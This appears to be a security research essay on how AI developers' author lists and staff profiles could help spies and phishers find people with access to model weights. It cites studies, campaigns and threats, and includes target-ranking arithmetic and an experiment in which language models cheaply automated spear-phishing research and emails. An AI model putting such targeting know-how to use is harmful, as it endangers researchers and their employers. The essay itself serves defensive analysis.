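DeepSeek's report on its V3 model divided 197 people into research and engineering (148), data annotation (30), and business and compliance (17), with two people in more than one category. Its report on the R1 model marked 18 of 194 people as core contributors. Anyone who compares the two lists can learn both what a person named in them does and whether they were a core contributor to R1.

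The lists also hinted at who would become more prominent. An early DeepSeek paper named 53 people in teams such as data annotation and design without crediting them as authors. Forty of them were authors of at least one later paper.

The publication database provided career histories. Of the 201 people with known affiliations, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 49 had spent time at an American one, 31 of them for a single year. Zegart and Johnston used these figures to argue about US policy on talent, but an individual's record can also show former universities, likely acquaintances and countries of residence, which could help someone invent a pretext for contacting that person.

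The method can also be used on companies outside China. For comparison, the two researchers gathered citation figures for the 265 people credited in OpenAI's report on its o1 model.

Some of the DeepSeek career histories look wrong. OpenAlex placed 15 of the authors at American institutions in 2025, and the employers included a children's hospital and a pharmaceutical company. Some of these are more likely to be mix-ups between people with the same name than real moves from language models into medicine. Chinese names are particularly easy to confuse when written in Latin letters. The authors were also hard to count, because nine people appeared in only one of two public versions of the R1 author list.

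In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers that covered seven papers, including the report on DeepSeek-V4. The number of authors had grown from 223 to 356, but the number on every paper was still 31. These should be the same 31 people, since anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, although the update used a stricter rule for whom to include. If so, this group was still contributing to DeepSeek's main models more than two years after the first report. A recruiter or a spy could use this to narrow 356 names to 31.

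Being named on every paper from an organisation is evidence that someone has worked there a long time and knows its work broadly, but not that they have access to the model weights or help make the most important decisions.

### Harmless facts in combination

The 31 recurring authors illustrate aggregation, in which facts that are harmless on their own become sensitive when combined. DeepSeek chose to publish each author list, but comparing the lists also identifies its most consistent contributors, which it may not have chosen to reveal.

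In the study of six technology companies, too, no employee revealed how many managers the company had or how its offices were connected, but Fire and colleagues could estimate both from thousands of profiles. They point out that many privately held companies treat such figures as confidential.

Aggregation can also reveal what an organisation is about to do. In a hypothetical case, five researchers at one developer have published regularly on robotics. Over three months they all stop, two mention "something new" on their profiles, and the company advertises for engineers with warehouse experience. No one has disclosed a secret, but a rival might reasonably guess that the company is preparing a warehouse robot and that these five people are building it.

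Phishing uses deceptive messages to make people click a link or reveal a password. To write one, an attacker may need only a contact address and a few facts about the recipient's work. In *Plenty of Phish in the Sea*, Urban, Große-Kampmann and colleagues (2020) measured how often organisations expose both. They examined 27 companies, two government agencies and one non-profit, using almost 5 million websites, more than 250,000 documents and over 18,000 social media profiles.

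Some of the information came from hidden details in ordinary office documents, which few employees think about. These can include the author's name, an email address and the software that created the document. Together with the title, they can show who works on a subject, with whom and on what program. Social media profiles and job advertisements can add more detail.

Urban and colleagues concluded that 25 of the 30 organisations (83%) exposed several facts about their employees that an attacker could use for sophisticated phishing. On average, 71% of the employees they identified had left several such facts in public, such as their supervisor, the focus of their work or the software they used.

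The sample cannot support the 83% as a figure for companies in general, although other authors often quote it that way. The researchers chose mostly large international firms, with an emphasis on banks and payment companies, and the average organisation had about 55,000 employees. A large organisation has more people who might expose something. The 71% leaves out employees who had no public trace, because the researchers could not identify them. The study measured what was available to an attacker but did not test whether anyone would fall for a message based on it.

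It is harder to establish how often real attackers use such information. The same researchers read 93 public reports on attacks by well-resourced groups, many of them working for governments. The attackers got in through phishing emails in 80% of the attacks, but 91% of the reports contained nothing about how they had researched their victims. To a public website's owner, an attacker reading it looks like any other visitor, so this stage rarely leaves evidence.

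Employees cannot easily prevent aggregation because nobody controls all the pieces. A researcher can judge whether a post reveals a secret, but not what it will reveal once a stranger combines it with a colleague's profile and next year's author list. The employer is better placed to see how the pieces fit together, but it cannot edit its employees' old papers or their friends' photographs.

### What language models changed

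For most of this history, researchers were protected mainly because targeting them was tedious. Someone had to read the profiles, discard the wrong matches and write a message to each remaining person. Language models can now do much of this work.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested the whole process on 101 volunteers recruited mainly through universities. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field, and believed they had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails. For the two groups that were sent AI-written emails, a system based on GPT-4o searched the web for each person and wrote a profile of their projects, interests and collaborators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write an email.

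The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25. In the control group, which received an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated email, and 56% for automated email that a person had checked and sometimes corrected.

The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8%, the system found the right person but little information, and in 4% it described somebody else. These figures depend partly on the volunteers having provided their affiliation and field, which the researchers say made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common. An attacker starting from an AI developer's author list has much the same advantage.

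The experiment gives less support to the idea that detailed profiles make people click. The human experts knew only that their recipients were students or researchers, and sent everyone in their group the same emailed invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects. It did as well as automated emails that mentioned individual work. About 40% of those who answered questions about the AI emails said the personal content had increased their trust, compared with about 20% for the experts' email. With 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

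The click rates may not apply to AI developers' staff either. Students looking for research posts had good reason to click on an offer of one, and people who click a link may not go on to enter a password. But only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any sign of activity, so the rate among those who read the emails may have been higher.

The saving in time was much clearer. Working by hand on four people, Heiding and colleagues took about 23 minutes to research each person and 10 minutes to write the email. With an AI system and a human checker, both steps together took less than three minutes per person. The fully automated version needed no human time and cost about four cents per email. For a technical report with 400 names, the manual method would take around 224 hours, or more than five working weeks, and the fully automated method would cost $16.

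The AI emails had also improved quickly. The researchers would have left 71% of them unchanged, compared with 25% in a similar study a year earlier. The models never refused to research a person.

Both models are now far behind the best available, so an attacker in late 2026 should be able to produce more accurate profiles. The effect on click rates is less clear, because defenders have better models too. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails when the researchers asked whether they were suspicious, and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones.

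Cheap profiling makes a plain alphabetical list of names almost as useful as a detailed contribution statement to an attacker who messages everyone on the list. When researching one person took half an hour, an attacker with 400 names had a reason to rank them first, and a detailed contribution statement saved a lot of work. When a profile costs four cents, the attacker can write to all 400 and see who responds, although so many messages are more likely to alert the company.

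Ranking targets remains useful for approaches that still take a person's time, such as a series of conversations with a supposed recruiter or an attempted bribe. An attacker can make only a few of these and has to choose whom to target.

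## How well does such a map show who holds access?

An accurate map of who works with whom at a developer can still be wrong about who holds access. Precision is the share of people on a target list who hold access, so an attacker with a low-precision list spends most of their effort on people who don't. Recall is the share of all access holders who appear on the list, so an attacker with a low-recall list misses many of them. Fire and colleagues measured precision when they found that, on average, 76% of the 20 highest-ranked employees were managers.

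### An author list as a target list

Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, and 60 of them (3%) can read the weights of its best model. Its latest technical report names 300 authors, including 30 of the 60. Anyone who treats the author list as a list of access holders will wrongly include 270 people and miss 30 others. The developer also credits 40 people for its training infrastructure (the computer systems it trains models on), and 20 of them can read the weights.

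| Source of names | Names | Access holders | Precision | Recall | Chance that ten approaches reach at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all staff | 2,000 | 60 | 3% | 100% | 26% |
| Author list | 300 | 30 | 10% | 50% | 65% |
| Infrastructure credit | 40 | 20 | 50% | 33% | 99.9% |

The last column gives the chance that at least one of ten approaches reaches an access holder, assuming the approaches are independent. If each has a probability p of reaching one, all ten miss with probability (1 − p)^10, so the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^10. For the author list, p is 0.1, which gives 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

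An author list can therefore be a poor indicator of whether any one person holds access and still help an attacker who can try several people. Much of that help may come from a small part of the list. If the 40 infrastructure staff are among the 300 authors, only ten of the other 260 (3.8%) hold access, so choosing from those 260 is hardly better than choosing staff at random.

The 99.9% figure is less certain than it looks because errors in a list often share a cause. For example, the developer may have moved the weights to a new system after publishing the credit and closed the whole team's accounts on the old one. If there is a 20% chance that this happened, the attacker has at most an 80% chance of reaching someone with access, even after approaching all 40 people.

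An attacker who reaches an access holder may still fail to compromise them. The person may ignore the message or report it, and someone who agrees to help may be unable to get a copy past the company's monitoring. If one in 20 approaches to an access holder succeeded, approaching ten people named in the infrastructure credit would have a 22% chance of compromising at least one access holder. The chance would be 5% for ten people from the author list and 1.5% for ten people chosen at random.

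Recall matters more to an attacker who can contact everyone on a list. With the same success rate, contacting all 40 infrastructure staff would work 64% of the time, and contacting all 300 authors would work 79% of the time, because the author list includes 30 access holders instead of 20. Contacting the authors is also much more likely to be detected. If each recipient had a 2% chance of telling the security team, the chance of at least one report would be 55% with 40 messages and 99.8% with 300.

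Outsiders can't calculate such a map's precision or recall for a real developer because they don't know who has access. Even the number of people with access is rarely public. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the director of RAND's Meselson Center, said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the laboratories that took security most seriously. Nevo mentioned model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model.

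The fewer people at a developer have access, the more an attacker gains from knowing who they are. If 300 of the fictional developer's 2,000 staff had access, an attacker who approached ten staff at random would have an 80% chance of reaching at least one of them, and would have little use for a list. Nevo's figure is more than two years old, and laboratories may have cut access since then.

### Authors without access

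Some authors never had access to the weights. Honorary authors receive credit for seniority or general support, and part-time authors may have spent a few weeks on one test. Authorship can be even broader in company reports than in scientific papers. Business and compliance staff make up 27% of the names in DeepSeek's September 2026 report.

Other authors have changed jobs or moved to another project, so the list is out of date. This matters less to an attacker who wants research secrets, because former employees may still remember them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk and AI, reports that the UK's technical authority for personnel security used to define an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access. Since 2023 its definition has covered anyone who has or previously had authorised access or knowledge. A departed author who means no harm belongs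 on a list of insiders only under the newer definition.

Developers also restrict access within teams. Nevo described ways for employees to work with weights without being able to copy them. In one, staff can run only programs the company has approved in advance. In another, researchers can run any code on a secure server, but the server limits how fast data comes back, perhaps to 100 bits per second. Copying one terabyte at that speed would take about 2,500 years.

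Such restrictions can be invisible even to colleagues. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gets access to unreleased ones. METR (2026) explained in February that only the researchers evaluating a model can run it and see its answers. Everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename, and its evaluators keep their code in a separate copy that other staff can't open. An outsider who knew every METR employee's name and job title still wouldn't know who was testing which model.

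### Access holders who are not authors

Half of the fictional developer's access holders do not appear on its author list. Some might be system administrators, who maintain the storage and can often override its permissions. Others might be security staff who investigate suspicious activity, or engineers who restore lost files from backups. None of this work is research, so a scientific paper has no obvious place to credit it. Some of these employees may describe their jobs on professional networks, but a general title such as "systems engineer" does not show whether someone looks after the model weights.

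Contractors are even harder to find on a map of the company because they work for other businesses, which the developer may never name. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used it to run Anthropic models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. This access lasted several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026. Nobody took model weights or customer data. The contractors would not have appeared in Anthropic's author lists or in its own record of who had permission to use Mythos Preview.

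Employees of cloud companies may also have access to the weights, because developers rent computers from these companies. Whether these employees count as insiders is disputed. One contribution to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online debate about Anthropic's security rules, argues that the company's use of the word clearly excludes employees of Amazon and Google. A thief would care less about the definition than about what a technician in the data centre could physically reach, which nobody could learn from the developer's papers.

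#### Outside evaluators

In late 2026 two leading developers began giving outside evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members. They use Anthropic's equipment and offices, and have about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams.

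METR disclosed in its first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind the report's main conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. By that account, people at METR know things that would help a competitor, but the report does not establish that they can copy model weights.

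OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project at OpenAI's offices.

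*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive if their work requires it. The list includes source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Mowshowitz argues that this still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. The specific access an assessor has matters more to a thief than whether it is called employee-level. METR can sample from checkpoints, meaning it can run the model and read its output, without holding a copy. Goodfire's researchers will examine the inside of OpenAI's models, and Nevo thought some people might need the weights themselves for this type of work.

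An outsider who mapped Anthropic or OpenAI from its own papers would miss all of these evaluators. But their employers are much smaller than the developers and have announced the projects, in some cases with the number of people and the length of the stay. This could narrow a search more than a 300-name author list would, although many of the employers' other staff have no such access.

Attackers targeted evaluators before these agreements began. METR (2026) disclosed in August that hackers had probed its systems in May and tried to phish its staff. Someone had warned METR that the hackers seemed to want money and might be looking for access to the most advanced AI models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

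An attacker who reaches someone without sensitive access can still cause losses, as an earlier theft at METR shows. In March an intruder broke into a server that a METR researcher had set up and stole an API key. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or developers' confidential information, so the key worked only for public models, but the thief used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. METR suspects that the thief found the server by looking through newly registered websites rather than by targeting the researcher by name.

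### What recruiters have learned

Recruiters build much the same map as a spy would, and they find out whether it was right once they have hired someone. Their experience is therefore a natural test of how well public information shows who has access, at least to research secrets.

华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese article on the competition for AI staff, reports that employers want people who know the "recipe" for a successful model, including its size, its data mixture and the tricks that made the training work. Much of this never appears in papers. A single full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing power, so preventing one mistake may be worth several years of an employee's salary.

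A headhunter quoted in the article said only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. One of ByteDance's recruiters said the company's list had a few hundred names when it began a concentrated effort to hire core researchers in 2024. These figures are rough, and headhunters can charge more when candidates seem scarce. But DeepSeek's September report alone lists more than twice as many people as the headhunter estimated for all of China. If ten Chinese developers shared the 200 equally, each would have 20, or about 4% of a list as long as DeepSeek's.

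Early in the race, employers paid for the name of a project without checking closely what a candidate had done on it. 徐 (2026), in *AI人才3次大迁徙*, quotes a headhunter who recalled that after Baidu released its Wenxin chatbot in 2023, the name "Wenxin" on a CV was enough to raise a candidate's pay offers sharply. Three companies might offer the same person 2 million, 3 million and 5 million yuan. A former Baidu executive said that the core algorithm team had about 100 people, while several hundred took part if the staff who managed computing power, software and data were included. If 400 people could truthfully put Wenxin on their CVs, only about a quarter of them were on the core team.

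Some of the other 300 would still be useful targets for a thief. Staff who allocate computing power may know little about designing a model, so they would be a poor hire for a company that wants to learn how to build one. But they may have more control than the researchers do over the machines that hold the weights.

Three years later, in September 2026, the technology outlet 雷峰网 reported in *独家丨BAT 天价挖 Gemini 大牛，可惜都挖错了* that China's largest internet companies had paid "sky-high" prices for researchers from Google's Gemini project and hired the wrong ones. Some had worked only at the edges of pre-training or of the later training stages. Others were managers who were not responsible for the most important part of pre-training. A person familiar with the hiring thought that one company had only recently found the right sort of specialist, possibly the first in this round of recruitment.

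The companies had started with Google's offices in Silicon Valley, where most of the well-known American AI developers are based. But a researcher there told 雷峰网 that Google deliberately keeps its core pre-training staff at Google DeepMind in Britain, where competitors are less likely to poach them. If so, the recruiters had identified the right employer and project but the wrong office.

雷峰网 relied on anonymous sources, some of whom had reasons to exaggerate. Gemini employees, for example, may enjoy belittling colleagues who left for more money. The specialist said to be the right hire had only just started. The article gives no salaries. It also doesn't count the good and bad hires, so readers can't calculate how often the recruiters chose well. Still, the companies were wealthy, had industry contacts and technical experts, and could interview every candidate. An outsider with only author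 lists and profiles would probably do worse at finding the few people who know the core methods.

Finding the right people does not guarantee a reply either. Headhunters in China learned to look for names and email addresses in papers, code repositories and social media posts, then began using AI to read the papers and write a personal message to each author. 华尔街见闻 reports that soon so many were doing this that researchers recognised the style and stopped answering. The headhunters went back to personal introductions and to waiting around at conferences and university gates. The volunteers Heiding and colleagues tested were not receiving a stream of similar emails, so AI researchers at famous companies may now be harder to fool than those volunteers were.

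### From recruiting to espionage

Recruiting tests only how well a map shows who has knowledge. A new employer soon learns whether a hire understands pre-training, but has no lawful reason to find out whether that person could have copied the previous employer's weights. The disappointing Gemini hires may have had full access to the model's weights or none.

A spy may need only one useful person, while a company that wants to build a better model needs an exceptional one. A manager who can't explain how to tune a training run may know which projects exist, who is responsible for them and which ones failed. An engineer with a minor role in the project may have a working login. Many of the people who were wrong for the Chinese companies could have been good enough for an intelligence service.

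Nevo illustrated how quickly the risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access, when any one of them could steal the weights. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and their chief executive is 98% confident in each of them. The probability that none will steal the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance that at least one will. The 98% is illustrative, not measured. The calculation treats the employees' decisions as independent, although a pay dispute or a political quarrel could affect many of them at once.

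Companies can protect themselves against poaching in ways that make espionage easier. A ByteDance employee quoted in the 华尔街见闻 article said that the company's model unit keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that work can continue if a competitor hires one of them away. This also gives a spy two groups of people who know the same methods. ByteDance has good reason to worry about losing a team, since an employee of another large company described picking out the ten most important people at a competitor and trying to hire each of them. If they refused, the employee's company encouraged them to leave to start their own companies and offered to help them find investors.

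In other ways, recruiters have an easier job than spies. They can contact hundreds of people openly, and a refusal does them almost no harm. A researcher who refuses a spy may alert the developer, and the spy may then lose the chance to approach anyone else. Someone who would change employers for three times the salary may also refuse to commit a crime for the same money. The number of researchers a competitor has hired is therefore no guide to how many would help a foreign government.

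Someone posing as a recruiter could correct many of the errors in a map built from public sources before hiring or bribing anyone. They could ask candidates what they worked on, who else was involved and what they were allowed to use, which are ordinary interview questions. According to 华尔街见闻, some candidates also describe their team's methods in job interviews, which have become the most common way for technical details to leak.

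## What is known about adversaries using researchers' public identities?

Western governments accuse Chinese intelligence officers of posing as recruiters on a large scale, and a security firm has twice caught hackers writing to small groups of people who work on AI. There is good evidence that spies sort people by their likely access, weaker evidence that they single out AI staff, and the weakest evidence that any attack depended on a name being public. These reports therefore don't prove that published names help thieves steal from AI developers.

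### Choosing people by their profiles

On 3 June 2026, the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint bulletin about spies who pose as employers. The full text is in the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*. The agencies say Chinese military intelligence officers claim to work for consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms outside China, and advertise online for foreign policy and defence analysts. The officers rank résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. Successful applicants write reports for a few hundred to several thousand dollars each, and the supposed client asks for increasingly privileged material.

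This is the ranking stage of targeting, in which the officers rank people by their access, but they use résumés that applicants have sent them rather than public profiles. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reported that recruiters were shifting from contacting people on LinkedIn to waiting for replies to thousands of advertisements. Applicants supply their own career history and contact details, so the spy avoids most of the matching errors that occur in a map built from public sources. Someone with no online profile would still end up on the list if they answered an advertisement.

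The Canadian edition also includes general advice about foreign intelligence services, which is more relevant to the use of public profiles. It describes proxies who identify and research targets before anyone makes contact. These services also try to recruit targets' friends and family, and their fake recruiters collect mutual contacts to make their profiles look genuine. A researcher's visible connections can therefore help a fake recruiter deceive a colleague. It is less clear what sources the proxies use, and they might include purchased data as well as public profiles.

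An earlier American notice, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (April 2025), warned that foreign services, particularly China's, were using fake consultancies, headhunters and think tanks to approach people with government backgrounds who wanted new jobs. It advised employees to be careful about what they post about their work, especially their security clearances, because this could attract unwanted attention. It does not give the number of people whom spies found this way. Together with the Australian figures on profiles that advertise sensitive work, the notice shows that people disclose such work online and that counterintelligence officers expect spies to read what they disclose.

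China rejects the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson told The Record that the alleged threat was "entirely fabricated" and called the Five Eyes the world's largest intelligence network. The Chinese embassy in London made much the same statement on 4 June, according to Insurance Journal's *LinkedIn China Spying Threat Prompts Warning From US, Allies* (2026). The agencies say they have identified people who did this work, and that prosecutions, job losses and revoked clearances followed. They don't name any cases or say how many there were, so outsiders cannot check the scale of the problem.

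LinkedIn did not dispute the warning. It said that fake accounts break its rules and that it remains "focused on detecting state-sponsored abuse", according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Spies Using LinkedIn, Job Sites to Recruit Western Workers* (2026). Removing fake recruiters makes it harder for spies to approach people through the site, but doesn't affect those who only read genuine profiles there and make contact elsewhere.

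A case from journalism shows more clearly how people can be approached after publishing under their own names. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes suspicious emails and LinkedIn messages that ICIJ reporters began to receive after it published *China Targets*, an investigation into how China pursues its critics abroad. One supposed consultancy offered $300 an article plus bonuses. Another wanted help with research on China's repression of the Uyghurs, and later sent a link that resembled ones Chinese state-backed hackers had used.

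The senders could learn from the published investigation who knew about the subject and what to ask them, just as they could from a research paper's author list and title. The approaches came after publication, which suggests that publication prompted them, but ICIJ has no comparison group of reporters who worked on the investigation without credit. Hackers had also impersonated ICIJ journalists in messages to activists and Taiwanese officials, so public names helped them both to find targets and to deceive other people.

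The Five Eyes bulletin's list of people at risk begins with security clearance holders and military personnel, then extends to academics, journalists, think tank employees and anyone with links to defence, security, policy or economics. An AI developer's policy adviser could fit one of these groups, but an engineer who improves training software and has no government connections would not obviously do so. The bulletin does not mention AI developers.

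### AI staff as targets

The best evidence that hackers have singled out AI staff comes from May 2024, when researchers at the security firm Proofpoint reported that a Chinese-speaking group had attacked fewer than ten people. All of them had ties to the same "leading U.S.-based artificial intelligence organization", according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Because the targets were so few and all tied to one organisation, the attackers almost certainly chose the organisation first and then looked for names.

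The hackers could have found those names on an author list, or through a conference, an earlier break-in or a marketing database. The small number of targets may mean that the hackers chose them carefully, or that Proofpoint saw only part of a larger campaign, since a security firm has the best view of attacks on its own customers.

Proofpoint's second case is more recent and better documented, but the targets did not work for AI developers. *Hallucinating Credibility* (Proofpoint, 2026) describes how a China-aligned group that Proofpoint calls TA419 wrote to fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, including think tanks and universities. Proofpoint did not name the recipients but said they included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. The hackers appear to have selected people by subject rather than by employer, which is easy to do because public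 policy experts publish and speak under their own names.

The hackers in this campaign used an AI developer's employee only as a disguise. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee to contact an AI policy analyst at a think tank. According to Stan, they used the subject line to request feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An analyst in that field might well expect such a question from someone senior at Anthropic. To use this pretext, the hackers had to know of a suitable employee, but the employee did not need access to anything.

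From 8 July the group used other identities, including those of an economist and Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The emails invited recipients to join a fake advisory committee on AI policy or to help with a Senate report on AI export controls.

Using a real person's name also gave the recipients a way to check the sender's identity. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story, identified one recipient as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a university research centre. Engler thought the email from "Parker" seemed slightly off, asked other people in the field and learned that the sender was an impostor. Parker knew of two people who had received such messages. A famous name makes an impostor more convincing, but the impersonation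 may not last long in a small professional community where people know one another.

Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone", so the campaign is weak evidence of an attempt to steal model weights or research secrets. It may still have helped such an attempt, because AI policy experts correspond with developers' staff, and a stolen mailbox would show who knows whom.

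Using this campaign to show whom Chinese intelligence selects is also partly circular. Proofpoint attributed the campaign to a China-aligned group based on its malware, its servers and its targets, which matched Chinese intelligence priorities. The malware and servers are separate evidence of who was responsible. But because the targets also helped identify the hackers, they are not fully independent evidence of what Chinese intelligence wants. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

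Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue, as Constantin reports. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in investor filings, but the statement about false applicants describes something that had already happened. These applicants target a company rather than a particular employee, and they need little more than a job advertisement to start.

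### Whether an attack needed a public name

To show that an attack required a public identity, an investigator would have to establish where the attacker found the name and whether another source or another person would have worked just as well. No case involving an AI developer comes close to this standard. The hackers in the 2024 campaign could have found their targets in several ways. TA419 needed a name for each disguise, but after impersonating an Anthropic employee it switched to a former official and then to an economist. If the Anthropic employee had not been publicly known, the group could probably have chosen someone else.

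The leak from the conference platform OpenReview is better evidence that adversaries sometimes need to know who a researcher is. To bribe one of a paper's few reviewers into changing its score, strangers had to know who the reviewers were. But they got the names from the leak, not from anything the reviewers had published.

Thieves who want model weights usually have alternatives to targeting a particular person, such as finding someone else with access or attacking the company's software. They are more likely to need a particular person when very few people can do what they want, such as approve a copy of the weights. Those people may also be the hardest to recognise from a public profile.

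Public information can help an attack without being essential to it. In guidance that accompanied the Five Eyes bulletin, Britain's National Protective Security Authority said that a person's insights and contacts can be valuable "pieces of the jigsaw", even if they are not secret. A list of a researcher's past projects might shorten a spy's preparation from a week to an hour. The spy could have managed without the list, but it would make attacks easier and perhaps more frequent. Investigators looking into a single theft would have trouble detecting that effect, because it concerns the number of attacks rather than whether one of them succeeds.

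### Threats and violence

The evidence that people in the AI industry face physical danger is much more concrete. Around 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an exterior gate. Nobody was injured. ABC7 News' *TX man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* reports that police arrested a suspect about an hour later at the company's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to set on fire.

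Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged the suspect, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device. He has pleaded not guilty. According to the federal complaint, quoted by the Journal, police found a document calling for crimes against the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. The document allegedly contained names and purported addresses for several of them. ABC7 News reports that the list also included apparent board members.

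If the allegation is true, the document was a target list, and its author chose people because they held top positions in the industry. Chief executives cannot do their jobs anonymously. Board members and major investors also appear in company announcements, but most are far less famous, so someone probably had to research their names. Their home addresses were more sensitive than their names. Removing researchers' names from an AI developer's papers would not make any of these people harder to find.

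Two days after the fire, two people in their twenties allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear whether they were targeting Altman specifically, so the shooting may have had nothing to do with AI.

Ordinary employees have also received threats. The Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports from police records that officers in San Francisco responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. In April a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin the children of its employees, a threat that could be made knowing only the company's name.

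Someone who wants to get close to staff may only need to know where they work. On 15 April a man entered Anthropic's lobby by following an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a guard an envelope bearing a top executive's name, said the executive was going to be killed, and claimed he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. The man had an executive's name to use, but the employee at the door was at risk simply by being there. San Francisco's district attorney similarly called the attack on Altman's home "an extreme danger" to people who work for his company.

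In an account of state espionage against technology firms, Constantin also mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff of Palantir, a data analysis company. A stalker can identify a company's staff by reading their profiles or by watching its entrance.

Publishing an ordinary employee's name also means a hostile stranger can single out that person. This happened to some of the reviewers whom the OpenReview leak exposed. In the April incidents at Altman's home and in Anthropic's lobby, however, the individual at the centre was an executive, and other employees were at risk because of where they worked. These incidents are a strong reason to protect home addresses and office entrances, but a much weaker reason to remove researchers' names from papers.

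### The missing thefts

The Five Eyes bulletin, the American notice and the coverage of Proofpoint's two campaigns contain no case in which someone traced stolen model weights or research secrets to an author list or a public profile. One may exist in court files or in a company's own records. Such a case would be hard to find if these thefts are rare, or if nobody discovers or reports how the thief chose the victim.

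Adversaries' use of researchers' public identities is plausibly rare, because most of the routes to research secrets that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified do not involve persuading or deceiving a person. Even a spy who takes a job at the company can learn who has access by talking to colleagues, without looking at public profiles. Stealing an entire set of weights may also be too difficult to happen often, however well the thief knows the staff.

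But this kind of theft would leave little evidence of how it began. An employee may pass on a research secret in a conversation without realising that the other person is a spy. Companies and governments may also keep quiet about thefts they discover.

A campaign may run for a long time before it becomes public. TA419 had been active since at least April 2025, but the first public report on it appeared in October 2026. The email in the name of an Anthropic employee became public after about eight months. These were attempts to steal passwords by email, which leave messages for investigators to examine, while a conversation at a conference leaves much less evidence.

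The lack of a public case proves little, as a rough calculation shows. Only 9% of the attack reports that Urban and colleagues read contained anything about how the attackers had researched their victims. Suppose thieves used public profiles in 20 thefts from AI developers, and 9% of public accounts would reveal how the thieves had researched the victim. The chance that no public account reveals the use of profiles then depends on how many of the thefts the developers detect and how many of those become public.

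| Thefts detected | Detected thefts made public | Thefts with a public account of how the victim was researched | Chance of no such account after 20 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.25% | 63% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.9% | 83% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09% | 98% |

The first two columns are assumptions, and the calculation treats the thefts as independent. The 9% comes from attacks on many kinds of organisation, and journalists might investigate a theft from a famous AI developer more thoroughly. Even so, if developers detected and disclosed every theft, it would take 32 thefts to bring the chance of silence below 5%. Under the third row's assumptions, it would take 332.

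The lack of a public case is therefore almost no evidence against a modest number of thefts that began with a public profile. It is stronger evidence against such thefts happening constantly, because some of the employees involved would probably confess, report an approach or appear in court. But it is not evidence that they do happen, so the belief that profiles have led to many thefts still needs positive support. The known campaigns provide evidence of approaches to people, but not of successful thefts.

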